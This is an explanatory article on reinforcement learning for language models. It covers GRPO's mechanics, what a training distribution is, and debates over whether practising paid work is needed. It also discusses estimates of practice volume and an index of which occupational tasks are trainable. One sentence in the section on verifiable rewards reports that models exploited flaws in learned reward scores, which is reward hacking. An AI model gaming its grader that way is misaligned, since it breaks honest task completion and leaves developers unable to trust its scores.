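# Bringing economically useful tasks within the training distribution of reinforcement learning for language models

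## What is a training distribution in reinforcement learning for language models?

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This has made language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, very strong in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Computers can't check most paid work this way. One proposal for making the models equally good at bookkeeping, contract review or market research is to have them practise tasks that resemble that work, which researchers call bringing economically useful tasks within the training distribution.

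Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they run a very large body of writing through the model and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used 30 trillion tokens to pre-train the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A pre-trained model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any document, but it has had little training in completing tasks. It gets that training in reinforcement learning, usually after briefly learning to imitate worked examples. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks as the major new training stage of 2025.

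### One spreadsheet task, taken apart

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and they give an office example that contains all the parts. The model is given a copy of Excel with a raw table of sales open and is asked to make a pivot table showing revenue by region. It clicks and types until it submits the result, and then a program compares its table with a reference solution.

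The copy of Excel, the sales file and the effects of every click make up the *environment*, the software setting in which the model acts. A *task* is one assignment in that environment, made up of the request and the *grader*, which here is the program that does the comparing but can also be a person or another model. One complete attempt is a *rollout*, and the record of every step, tool call and output in it is a *trajectory*. The grader gives the rollout a number called the *reward*, for example 1 if every regional total matches and 0 otherwise.

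Practitioners use these terms loosely, and some use "environment" to mean all of them together. *ClawGym II* (2026), which covers training on office work, divides the same unit slightly differently, into an instruction, a prepared workspace and a verifier. Distinguishing tasks from environments is still useful because one spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often contains just one.

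### From scores to learning

A reward of 1 means little on its own. Perhaps the task was so easy that any attempt would have earned it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets around this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. One round goes like this:

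1. The training software draws a task from the pool.
2. The current model makes $G$ separate attempts. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The grader scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
4. The software computes an *advantage* $A_i$ for each attempt: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The software changes the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less so.

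In symbols, the fourth step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries the revenue table eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Eight is a realistic group size. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used eight, Xiaomi used 16, and the original DeepSeek work used 64.

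The method is blunt. Every token in a successful rollout gets the same +1.73, including the tokens in which the model wandered off and formatted the wrong column. Only over many rollouts do the useful steps separate from the idle ones. To keep any single round from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the push on each token. If $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model produced the rollout, the quantity to maximise is

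$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, there is nothing further to gain from a token in a successful rollout once it has become 20% more probable. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Some developers have since dropped the division. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and Xiaomi starts from the same formula. In the spreadsheet example, this would give +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. A success still weighs three times as much as a failure within the group, but tasks the model almost always or almost never solves no longer get the extra weight that the division gave them.

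If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight succeed. In either case, the attempts provide no training signal, and the computing time spent on them is wasted. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards such groups and draws new tasks until the batch is full. Xiaomi's training loop also filters them out.

This matters a good deal for hard professional tasks. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 72% of the time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts before a task has yielded both a success and a failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 3 attempts at a 50% success rate and about 50 at 2%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success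 in 64 or 128 rollouts. Discarding the uniform groups has the drawback of tilting training towards tasks of medium difficulty. To counter this, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes more attempts at the harder tasks.

So reinforcement learning needs a model that can already do the task sometimes. Some evidence suggests that much of its effect comes from selecting among behaviours the model already has. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text and then applied reinforcement learning. The models quickly settled on the answer format of a single pre-training dataset, usually the one that had given the best accuracy. These models had at most a billion weights, while Xiaomi's larger model has roughly a trillion, so the finding may not apply to long runs on large models.

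### Learning by imitation

Reinforcement learning usually follows a stage of imitation called *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects example trajectories, from people or from another model, and trains the model to reproduce them token by token, without any reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in one framework. In both, each update combines many small changes to the probabilities of particular tokens, and each change has a weight. Supervised fine-tuning uses tokens from the chosen examples and gives every change a weight of 1. GRPO uses tokens from the model's own attempts, with weights that depend on the reward and can be negative, so the model can also learn to make the tokens in poor attempts less likely.

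A model can learn by imitation from a single good trajectory, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. Imitation therefore suits work where good examples are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek skipped imitation for a version called R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began the main model's training with thousands of curated examples.

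Most developers combine the two methods. For office tasks, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same record of outcomes to select fine-tuning examples and to supply rewards. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models, trained each with GRPO, and then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model.

### Why mathematics and code came first

The revenue table has a *verifiable reward*, meaning that an automatic check gives a definite answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took an existing method that used a learned model of human preferences for scoring and replaced that model with a checking function.

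A slightly different request, such as a memo on why the northern region fell behind, has no reference answer to match, so a person or a model judge has to assess the work, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The same training run can use both kinds of reward. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a test script scores programming tasks 1 or 0, while office tasks get a score between 0 and 1 that depends partly on a model judge. Office scores of 0.70 or more count as 1, and lower scores are left unchanged.

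DeepSeek kept learned scores out of the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen models exploit their flaws, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. Subjects with easy, exact checks were therefore the obvious place to begin. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no environment, just a comparison with the answer key. Code needs an environment, but tests can score it at scale, though a test may miss a fault or reject a sound solution. Material for coding tasks was also easy to find. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek mined millions of bug reports with their matching fixes from GitHub and built tens of thousands of working environments from them.

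Whether a machine could check the result mattered more than the subject in deciding which tasks were included in training. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's mathematics training because their correctness was hard to determine, and kept questions whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

### The distribution

The GRPO objective averages over tasks drawn from a pool, written in the papers as $q \sim P(Q)$. $P(Q)$ is the *training distribution*, meaning the range of tasks a model is trained on and how often each kind appears. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have published enough to show what a training distribution looks like.

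| Source | What the figures count | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Prompts | 66,000 general requests; 26,000 mathematics; 22,000 multiple-choice science; 17,000 programming; 15,000 logic |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Tasks with tools only | 50,275 search; 24,667 software repair; 5,908 problems solved by running code; 4,417 general, such as trip planning |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Share of tasks | 68% programming; 13% visual design; 12% general tool use; 4% cybersecurity; 3% context following |

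The number of tasks in a corpus can overstate how many a model trains on, because a run may use only a sample. The corpus in *AgentMercury* (2026) contains 43,300 business tasks set in 4,326 synthetic companies, but 200 steps of training used 3,200 of those tasks, or 7.4%. Training data can also vary in more than one way. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately counts distinct tasks, distinct environments, and rollouts for each task-environment pair. For example, a pool of ten thousand requests about one company's sales file gives a model very different practice from an equally large pool that repeats one request across ten thousand companies' files.

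Whether a task lies inside the distribution is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose a model has practised the revenue table many thousands of times. A table of costs by department differs slightly from that task in subject, while the same table in unfamiliar accounting software differs in tools. Xiaomi deliberately varies the software layer through which its models call their tools, because it reasons that training with only one could tie a model's methods to that layer.

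A training distribution can also extend to longer tasks. The mathematics questions in *DeepSeek-R1* averaged 122 tokens, and the R1-Zero run allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Rollouts in *MiMo-V2.6* average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

Ambiguity is harder to measure. DeepSeek's trip-planning example is an everyday task with unusually precise requirements. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. A program can check each of these conditions. A real client is more likely to ask for somewhere nice that isn't too expensive, and a model trained only on precise requests has had no practice working out what "nice" means to that client.

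The kind of output matters too. R1's reasoning tasks ended in a number, a formula, a multiple-choice answer or a piece of code, while the office tasks in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* end in spreadsheets, documents, slide decks and PDFs. The definition gives no common unit for these distances, so whether a task is "in distribution" is always partly a judgement. For example, a board memo about the northern region's bad quarter, written from forty files and a vague email, may be close to the revenue table in subject but far from it in every other respect.

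## Why would a model have to practise paid work to become good at it?

The proposal to bring paid work into the training distribution is based on the belief that skills learned on other tasks won't carry over to paid work, or won't carry over far enough. People's skills do carry over to some extent, and a model that has practised making revenue tables many thousands of times might also write a good board memo without practising memos. If models' skills carried over well enough, developers could keep training on mathematics and code, which are easy to grade, and wait for office work to improve.

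### Nair's argument

Ashvin Nair stated this belief plainly in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), a podcast interview from December 2025. Nair worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, then moved to Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, to lead its model development. He said that in 2022 he would have taken an AI winning gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, to mean that AI was solved. He was puzzled that AI had since reached that level and life had changed so little. Most working programmers would do poorly in that contest, yet AI companies were still struggling to automate most programming jobs.

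Nair said that reinforcement learning (RL), as labs now apply it to language models, "doesn't really generalize beyond the training distribution that much", but that within the distribution it can make a model the best in the world without a great deal of effort. He called this "peaky". (The automatic transcript has "picky" in the key passage, but "peaky" later on, which fits the meaning better.) He concluded that developers had to "bring the world of economically useful tasks in distribution for RL". In its episode notes, Latent Space wrote that RL fails to generalise, omitting Nair's qualification that it does to some extent, and in interesting ways.

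Laid out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Reinforcement learning improves a model mainly on tasks close to the ones it trained on.
2. Most paid work is far from contest problems in its tools, its length and its ambiguity.
3. So further training on contest problems will do little for most paid work.
4. So a developer who wants reinforcement learning to produce a good bookkeeper has to train the model on bookkeeping.

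*DeepSeek-R1* provides a little evidence for the first step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and found that the model was still limited at writing and answering general factual questions. DeepSeek added other kinds of training data for the main model.

The medal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model could fail at a job for lack of information rather than lack of practice. A contest problem comes with everything the contestant needs, but a job usually doesn't. Nair makes this point about his own work at OpenAI, where he spent a year studying how training settings interact and wrote little code. His results were a mass of graphs that he kept in his head, and a model would need all of them to do his job. He said the models' intelligence didn't feel like the bottleneck. In his view, companies first have to build products that give the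 model the whole context of a job, and then apply reinforcement learning. Programming is the easiest place to start because most of the context is already in the code.

A simulated bookkeeping task teaches a model to use the files in the simulation, which won't help much at a firm where the important facts are in an inbox the model can't open.

The second step is the least controversial. When announcing Mechanize, their company that builds training environments, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) listed what a simulation of real jobs has to include: using a computer, finishing long tasks that have no clear criteria for success, coordinating with other people, and changing priorities when blocked or interrupted. A mathematics problem with an answer key involves none of these. Some programming tasks involve using a computer, and very long ones have a little in common with the long, open-ended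 tasks on the list.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third alone. It also requires graders that can score the work, and that there is no easier way to teach the model the same skill. Nair included the second condition in his own conclusion, which holds "if we commit to using RL as a tool". He thought that some form of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its release, might change this within a year or so.

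### Every job, or enough variety

Nair's conclusion leaves open how much of the economy's work has to be included in training. In a job-by-job version of the proposal, nearly all of it does. A developer finds something valuable that its models do badly, builds tasks for it, adds them to the next training run, then repeats this for the next gap. This can work even with almost no *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks the model didn't train on, because the model only has to generalise within a job, for example from one company's books to another's. The drawback is that each new occupation costs about as much to add as the earlier ones did.

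Tom Reed, a critic of the idea that automated AI research will soon produce superintelligence, thinks AI progress already works this way. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he cites Mechanize's description of how it builds training environments, with one engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. He asks whether anyone expects to go on solving week-long problems "all the way into the singularity".

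In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare current reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Developers used to pre-train a model on general text and then fine-tune it separately for each task. GPT-3 was large enough, and trained on enough varied text, to attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat models fine-tuned for that task. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar change in reinforcement learning once developers train models across "thousands of diverse environments" instead of a few. The resulting model would adapt quickly to work it had never practised, so developers would not have to train it on every job.

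In both versions of the argument, current training transfers poorly, but for different reasons. One is that peakiness is built into reinforcement learning, in which case more varied training won't fix it. The other, from Barnett and colleagues, is that training is too narrow. Keeping the method fixed and varying the number of environments can help distinguish the two, and *Agent World Model* (2026) reports such a test with synthetic environments. On benchmarks from outside the training domains, training on 10 environments badly damaged the model's performance, 100 brought substantial gains and 526 brought more. This favours the narrow-training explanation, but benchmarks of tool use are very different from work such as closing a company's books.

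Nair's view is somewhere between the two versions. He thought a lab with data for every kind of work would probably gain from training on all of it together, with some generalisation between areas. He thought the obstacle was organisational, because hardly any company cares about all of those areas at once.

The tasks developers should build depend on which version is right. On the job-by-job version, a task is useful because it resembles real work, but if variety matters most, it needn't resemble anyone's job. So Barnett and colleagues want to get much of the volume from replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software to match its behaviour exactly, though they grant that few engineers spend their days doing this. They also doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all labour. They write that a model that can finish a complex software project from a precise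 design might still be poor at management, or at planning outside software.

Several of the people making these arguments have something to sell. Mechanize sells environments and training data, and in its founding announcement it described the potential market as the roughly $18 trillion that American workers earn each year. Nair was building models for Cursor's own product, and he ended the interview by inviting people who work on data and rewards for code to get in touch. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is an investor in Mechanize, though he doubts that labs can build in skills one by one like this. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check the numbers, especially when the people estimating how much practice models need also sell the materials for it.

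### The volume estimate

Barnett and colleagues measure practice by how long people would need to do the same tasks. They start with DeepSeek-R1, which they say DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, which they describe as about six years of continuous human effort. That means working day and night, and at 2,000 working hours a year the same problems would take 25 years.

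They estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10²³ operations. They then suppose a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many, to match the computation that leading labs use for pre-training. Multiplying six years by a thousand gives 6,000 years, and they settle on 10,000 as probably the right order of magnitude. They compare this with Windows Server 2008 and the video game GTA V, which they say each took roughly 10,000 years of human effort in total. If the figures for those two projects are in working years, the comparison understates the size of the run, because 6,000 years around the clock is about 26,000 working years.

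The scaling step is easier to judge with the parts written out. Suppose a run has $N$ distinct tasks, makes $E$ passes through them, and makes $G$ attempts at each task on each pass. If an attempt takes $L$ tokens and each token costs $k$ operations, the total computation is

$$C = N \cdot E \cdot G \cdot L \cdot k$$

If a person needs time $t$ per task, the human time in the pool is $H = N \cdot t$, so

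$$H = \frac{C \cdot t}{E \cdot G \cdot L \cdot k}$$

Human time grows a thousandfold with computation only if every other term on the right side of the equation stays constant. Barnett and colleagues state this assumption for $E$ and $G$, the number of passes and the group size, and acknowledge that nobody knows whether these will rise or fall. They also assume it, without saying so, for $k$, which rises with the size of the model, and for $t/L$, the human time that each token of the model's work replaces. Doubling the group size would halve the estimate. Longer tasks would not change the estimate as long as the model's attempts lengthened in proportion, but they would greatly reduce the number of tasks. Fifty million hours is 600 million five-minute problems, or about 6 million eight-hour assignments.

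The starting point is wrong, because the 600,000 were examples for supervised fine-tuning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek produced them by sampling answers, largely from a model that had already been through a round of reinforcement learning, and keeping the correct ones. Its reinforcement learning data contains only about 80,000 checkable problems, including mathematics. R1-Zero may have had more. Its run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek counts as 1.6 passes through the data, implying a pool of 208,000 questions (10,400 × 32 / 1.6). DeepSeek doesn't explain why this differs from the 80,000.

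| Problems in the pool | Continuous human time at five minutes each | After a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000, the figure in the essay | 5.7 years | 5,700 years |
| 208,000, implied by R1-Zero's step count | 2.0 years | 2,000 years |
| 80,000, the checkable problems DeepSeek lists | 0.8 years | 800 years |

The five minutes are also a guess. They are generous for a multiple-choice science question and stingy for an olympiad problem.

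A second error probably works in the opposite direction. DeepSeek gives 101,000 hours of computing on H800 chips for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the cost first became public in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which came out after the essay. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two runs would total roughly 5 × 10²³ operations if every chip ran at its peak. Real runs usually achieve less than half of that. If the true figure was 2 × 10²³, reaching 6 × 10²⁶ would take a 3,000-fold increase, and the two smaller pools in the table would grow to between about 2,300 and 6,000 years. "Thousands of years" is therefore still right as a rough answer, partly because the two errors offset each other.

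DeepSeek is now known to have used a group size of 16 attempts per question. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed it was 64, and used that figure to argue that labs would soon pay thousands of dollars per task. Under their other assumptions, the compute for one task in one run costs $480 with 64 attempts but $120 with 16. Xiaomi also used 16 for *MiMo-V2.6*, so the assumption of a steady group size has held in at least that case.

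The thousandfold increase has been slower to arrive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, about nine times the $284,000 that DeepSeek's two runs would have cost at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A thousandfold increase at that price would cost $284 million. Leading American labs spend more than Xiaomi, but perhaps less than outsiders had supposed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Even 10²⁶ operations spent entirely on reinforcement learning would give about 1,000 years of practice at the essay's ratio. The largest models may have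 used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models.

The number of environments has grown much faster. Xiaomi reports thousands for professional workflows alone in *MiMo-V2.6*. It trained an earlier model with reinforcement learning across about 120,000 coding environments, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). *SWE-Universe* (2026), which covers how to build such environments automatically, has "millions" in its subtitle. Developers passed "thousands of diverse environments" some time ago if we simply count them, but 120,000 software repositories, each with a bug to fix, are much less diverse than one would expect from the number.

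Even with better data, the estimate wouldn't measure how much practice produces general ability. Barnett and colleagues chose 6 × 10²⁶ operations because that is roughly what they thought labs use for pre-training, and then converted that amount of computation into years of work. A model might become a good generalist after 500 years of well-chosen practice, or still be good at only some tasks after 50,000.

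### Practice that a lab may be unable to build

Reed accepts the first step of Nair's argument, that models become good at what they get to practise, and he thinks this is why their abilities are so uneven. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. His evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise is mostly that AI companies hadn't shown that it does after more than a year of heavy investment. This is fairly weak evidence, since the companies publish little about their training, and Reed opens by warning readers about his "bombastic claims". His more interesting argument is about where the practice is supposed to come from.

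Reed says that for most work, the internet contains writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he says, meaning that no public archive shows, step by step, founders raising a second large round of investment. Learning a job from what people have written about it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better learning algorithms wouldn't help, because they would still have no record of the work to learn from.

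Reed thinks that for many jobs, models can't get the practice they need in environments that labs build. A lab that doesn't know what success in a job looks like can't tell whether its simulated version rewards the right thing. Some of the information also doesn't exist until people act. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose, so no simulator can contain the answer beforehand, however intelligent it is. Reed compares this with Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game that he plans for over several weeks. By about the fifth minute of play, his plan no longer predicts anything. He concludes that labs will have to get that practice by deploying models across the economy, or by running large parts of the economy themselves.

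If Reed is right, both versions of the proposal are limited, but more so for some work than for other work. The revenue table doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Reconciling accounts and checking a contract against a firm's standard terms mostly don't either, and an experienced professional can judge whether the result is acceptable without waiting for a market to respond. Reed exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, because AI companies do this work in-house and can learn from being their own customers. His objection is strongest for pricing, selling and negotiating. A developer can have a second model play the supplier in a negotiation, but the first model will then learn what works on that opponent, and a real supplier may respond quite differently.

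## Which kinds of work can be turned into training tasks?

In most jobs, only some of the tasks are easy for a developer to simulate. A bookkeeper reconciles accounts, which takes little more than files and an answer key to simulate, but also phones customers who haven't paid, which is harder. It therefore makes more sense to ask which tasks are trainable than which jobs are. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, to build the RL Feasibility Index. The index estimates how feasible reinforcement learning is for 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations.

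### A gate and eight scores

A language model scores each task using both the task description and the occupation's title, because the same words can describe very different work. For a statistical assistant, "prepare reports" means formatting tables of numbers, while for a chief sustainability officer it means pulling together qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

The model first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores 0 and is not rated further. Tomei and Klein Teeselink count only environments that exist in software, so a zero for bricklaying doesn't measure whether robots could learn it. If the task doesn't need a body, the model gives it a whole number from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score. To illustrate, the last two columns below give made-up scores for the revenue table and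 the board memo about the northern region's bad quarter.

| Dimension | What earns a 1 | What earns a 10 | Revenue table | Board memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts disagree about quality | A program can check the result | 9 | 4 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 9 | 7 |
| Observability | Key information is unwritten | Everything relevant is in digital form | 9 | 4 |
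| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 6 | 3 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | A single step | 7 | 4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and only on the whole | Immediate and step by step | 8 | 4 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary screens, no scripting | Text, code or a programming interface | 7 | 9 |
| Tangibility | No product to inspect | A self-contained product | 10 | 8 |

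If $\bar{S}_i$ is the average of the eight scores for task $i$, the index is

$$RL_i = \frac{\bar{S}_i - 1}{9} \times 100$$

The revenue table's scores add up to 65, so its average is 8.125 and its index is (8.125 − 1)/9 × 100 ≈ 79.2. The memo's scores add up to 43, for an average of 5.375 and an index of 48.6. That is close to the mean of 52.0 for tasks that pass the gate, so the memo would be a fairly ordinary piece of digital work. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that O*NET rates as important.

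The index measures whether someone could build the environment, not how much a model would learn in it. GRPO gets no signal from a task that the model always fails or always completes, so a task could score 90 and still be useless for training a current model because the model can already do it. The variability dimension is also debatable. Uniform tasks score high because they are easier to learn, but if Barnett and colleagues are right that general ability comes from varied practice, developers should want some of the variety that lowers a task's score.

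### Clerks at the top, executives lower down

In the current version of the index, which uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the scorer, 43.9% of tasks fail the physical gate. Data entry keyers score highest of any occupation, at 76.1, against an average of 29.0. Payroll clerks and proofreaders are also near the top. Among broad occupational groups, computer and mathematical work scores highest. Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that some of the high-scoring occupations are poorly paid, which weakens the business case for automating them.

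An older measure, from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), instead rates tasks by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time they take, without loss of quality. A team led by OpenAI had people and GPT-4 make these judgments. The most cited version gives a task 1 if a language model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores describe what models could do in early 2023.

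Across all occupations, these exposure scores correlate at 0.91 with the RL Feasibility Index. Much of that correlation comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that pass the gate, the correlation fell to 0.38.

Nuclear reactor operators and railroad conductors score low on the older measure and high on the new one. They write little, but instruments give them immediate feedback and their results are easy to check. Chief executives show the opposite pattern. A language model can help them draft and summarise, but there is no agreed test of a good strategic decision and no easy way to simulate the market it affects. This is close to Reed's objection that some work can't be practised outside the real economy.

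These contrasts involve fewer workers than the examples suggest. If "high" means above the median, 48 occupations are high on feasibility and low on exposure, and another 48 are the reverse. Together, the two groups hold under 9% of positions in a sample of 94 million, drawn mostly from online professional profiles. The groups also change a good deal with the method. Only 17 of the 48 occupations high on feasibility and low on exposure stay in that group when physical tasks are removed from both measures.

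### How far to trust the scores

Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran the same prompt through two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The correlation between any two of the three models' scores was about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, averaging 59.6 for tasks that pass the gate, but ranked occupations in nearly the same order.

This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on which of these three models does the scoring, but the ranking could still be wrong, because models that learned from much the same text can share a mistaken idea of what a railroad conductor does. The comparison with the older measure, for which both GPT-4 and people supplied labels, gives a hint of this. On tasks that pass the gate, the feasibility scores have a weak positive correlation with GPT-4's labels (0.38) and a slightly negative one with the human labels (−0.10).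 Careless human labeling could explain this pattern, but so could a way of reading task descriptions that language models share.

In an earlier version of the paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scoring model, office and administrative work scored highest and better-paid occupations were clearly more trainable. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of salary was associated with 12.7 more points on the index. In the current version, the same regression gives −1.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. A finding about which workers are most exposed therefore disappeared between versions, though the scoring model may not be the only thing that changed.

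Other researchers have found similar problems with exposure scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the dominant exposure rubric and identical tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%. Depending on the model, an estimated effect on employment in US counties ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* calls the approach "circular" because it uses AI to measure AI's reach. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) is more reassuring about rankings, as eight models mostly agreed on which tasks were more automatable, though they agreed much less on absolute scores. They disagreed most about administrative and clerical duties, the kind of work at the top of the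 feasibility index.

The equal weights are a separate problem that better scorers wouldn't fix. Each dimension counts for an eighth, so moving from 1 to 10 on one adds 12.5 points. A task with the lowest score on verification and perfect scores on everything else gets 87.5, well above the average for data entry keyers, even though no grader could tell good work from bad. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than the reverse. That seems true, but it is a reason to require both, and an average lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Although they call simulability a prerequisite, they give it the same weight as tool access.

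This matters less in practice because seven of the dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Tool access is the exception. Its correlation with any other dimension is at most 0.26, so a high score for it can easily raise the index of a task that is hard to grade. In the made-up scores for the memo, verification gets a 4, but tool access gets a 9 because writing a memo takes only text. If tool access had also been 4, the index would have been 41.7 instead of 48.6, although the memo would be just as hard to grade.

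A direct test of whether the scores predict what models can learn would be to train a model on high- and low-scoring tasks and compare the gains. The evidence so far is less direct. The earlier version of the paper found that after ChatGPT's release, job openings fell by 2.9% for each standard deviation increase in feasibility, a borderline significant result (p = 0.085). Employers can cut hiring for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the scores predict learning. The index is best used as a rough sorting of work. Payroll is plausibly easier to train on than running a company, but a five-point difference between two occupations probably means nothing.

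### What existing tasks cover

Even if much of this work is trainable, developers may not have built tasks for it. Their training tasks are mostly private, so researchers look at public benchmarks, the sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks are an imperfect substitute, but Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that they also shape what developers train on.

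Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to O*NET. A language model tags each benchmark prompt with the O*NET tasks it resembles, and a task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts. Of 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Mercor sells training data, and the market-research firm Sacra lists support for AI model training as part of Mercor's market. Mercor therefore benefits if developers believe that most of the economy is not yet covered. It acknowledges several choices that lower coverage. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, excludes those that leading models have already mastered, and limits how many can come from one family of jobs. The 90% also includes physical work, which no software environment could cover.

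However, counting occupations makes coverage look broader than it is. The 208 occupations contain 924 covered tasks, or between four and five each, while the average occupation in O*NET has about 20 tasks. The questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) also cover only part of an occupation's work, such as two of nine relevant work activities for purchasing agents and one of six for payroll clerks. Even if all 924 of Mercor's tasks were digital, they would be only about 9% of the roughly 10,000 tasks that pass Tomei and Klein Teeselink's gate.

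| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
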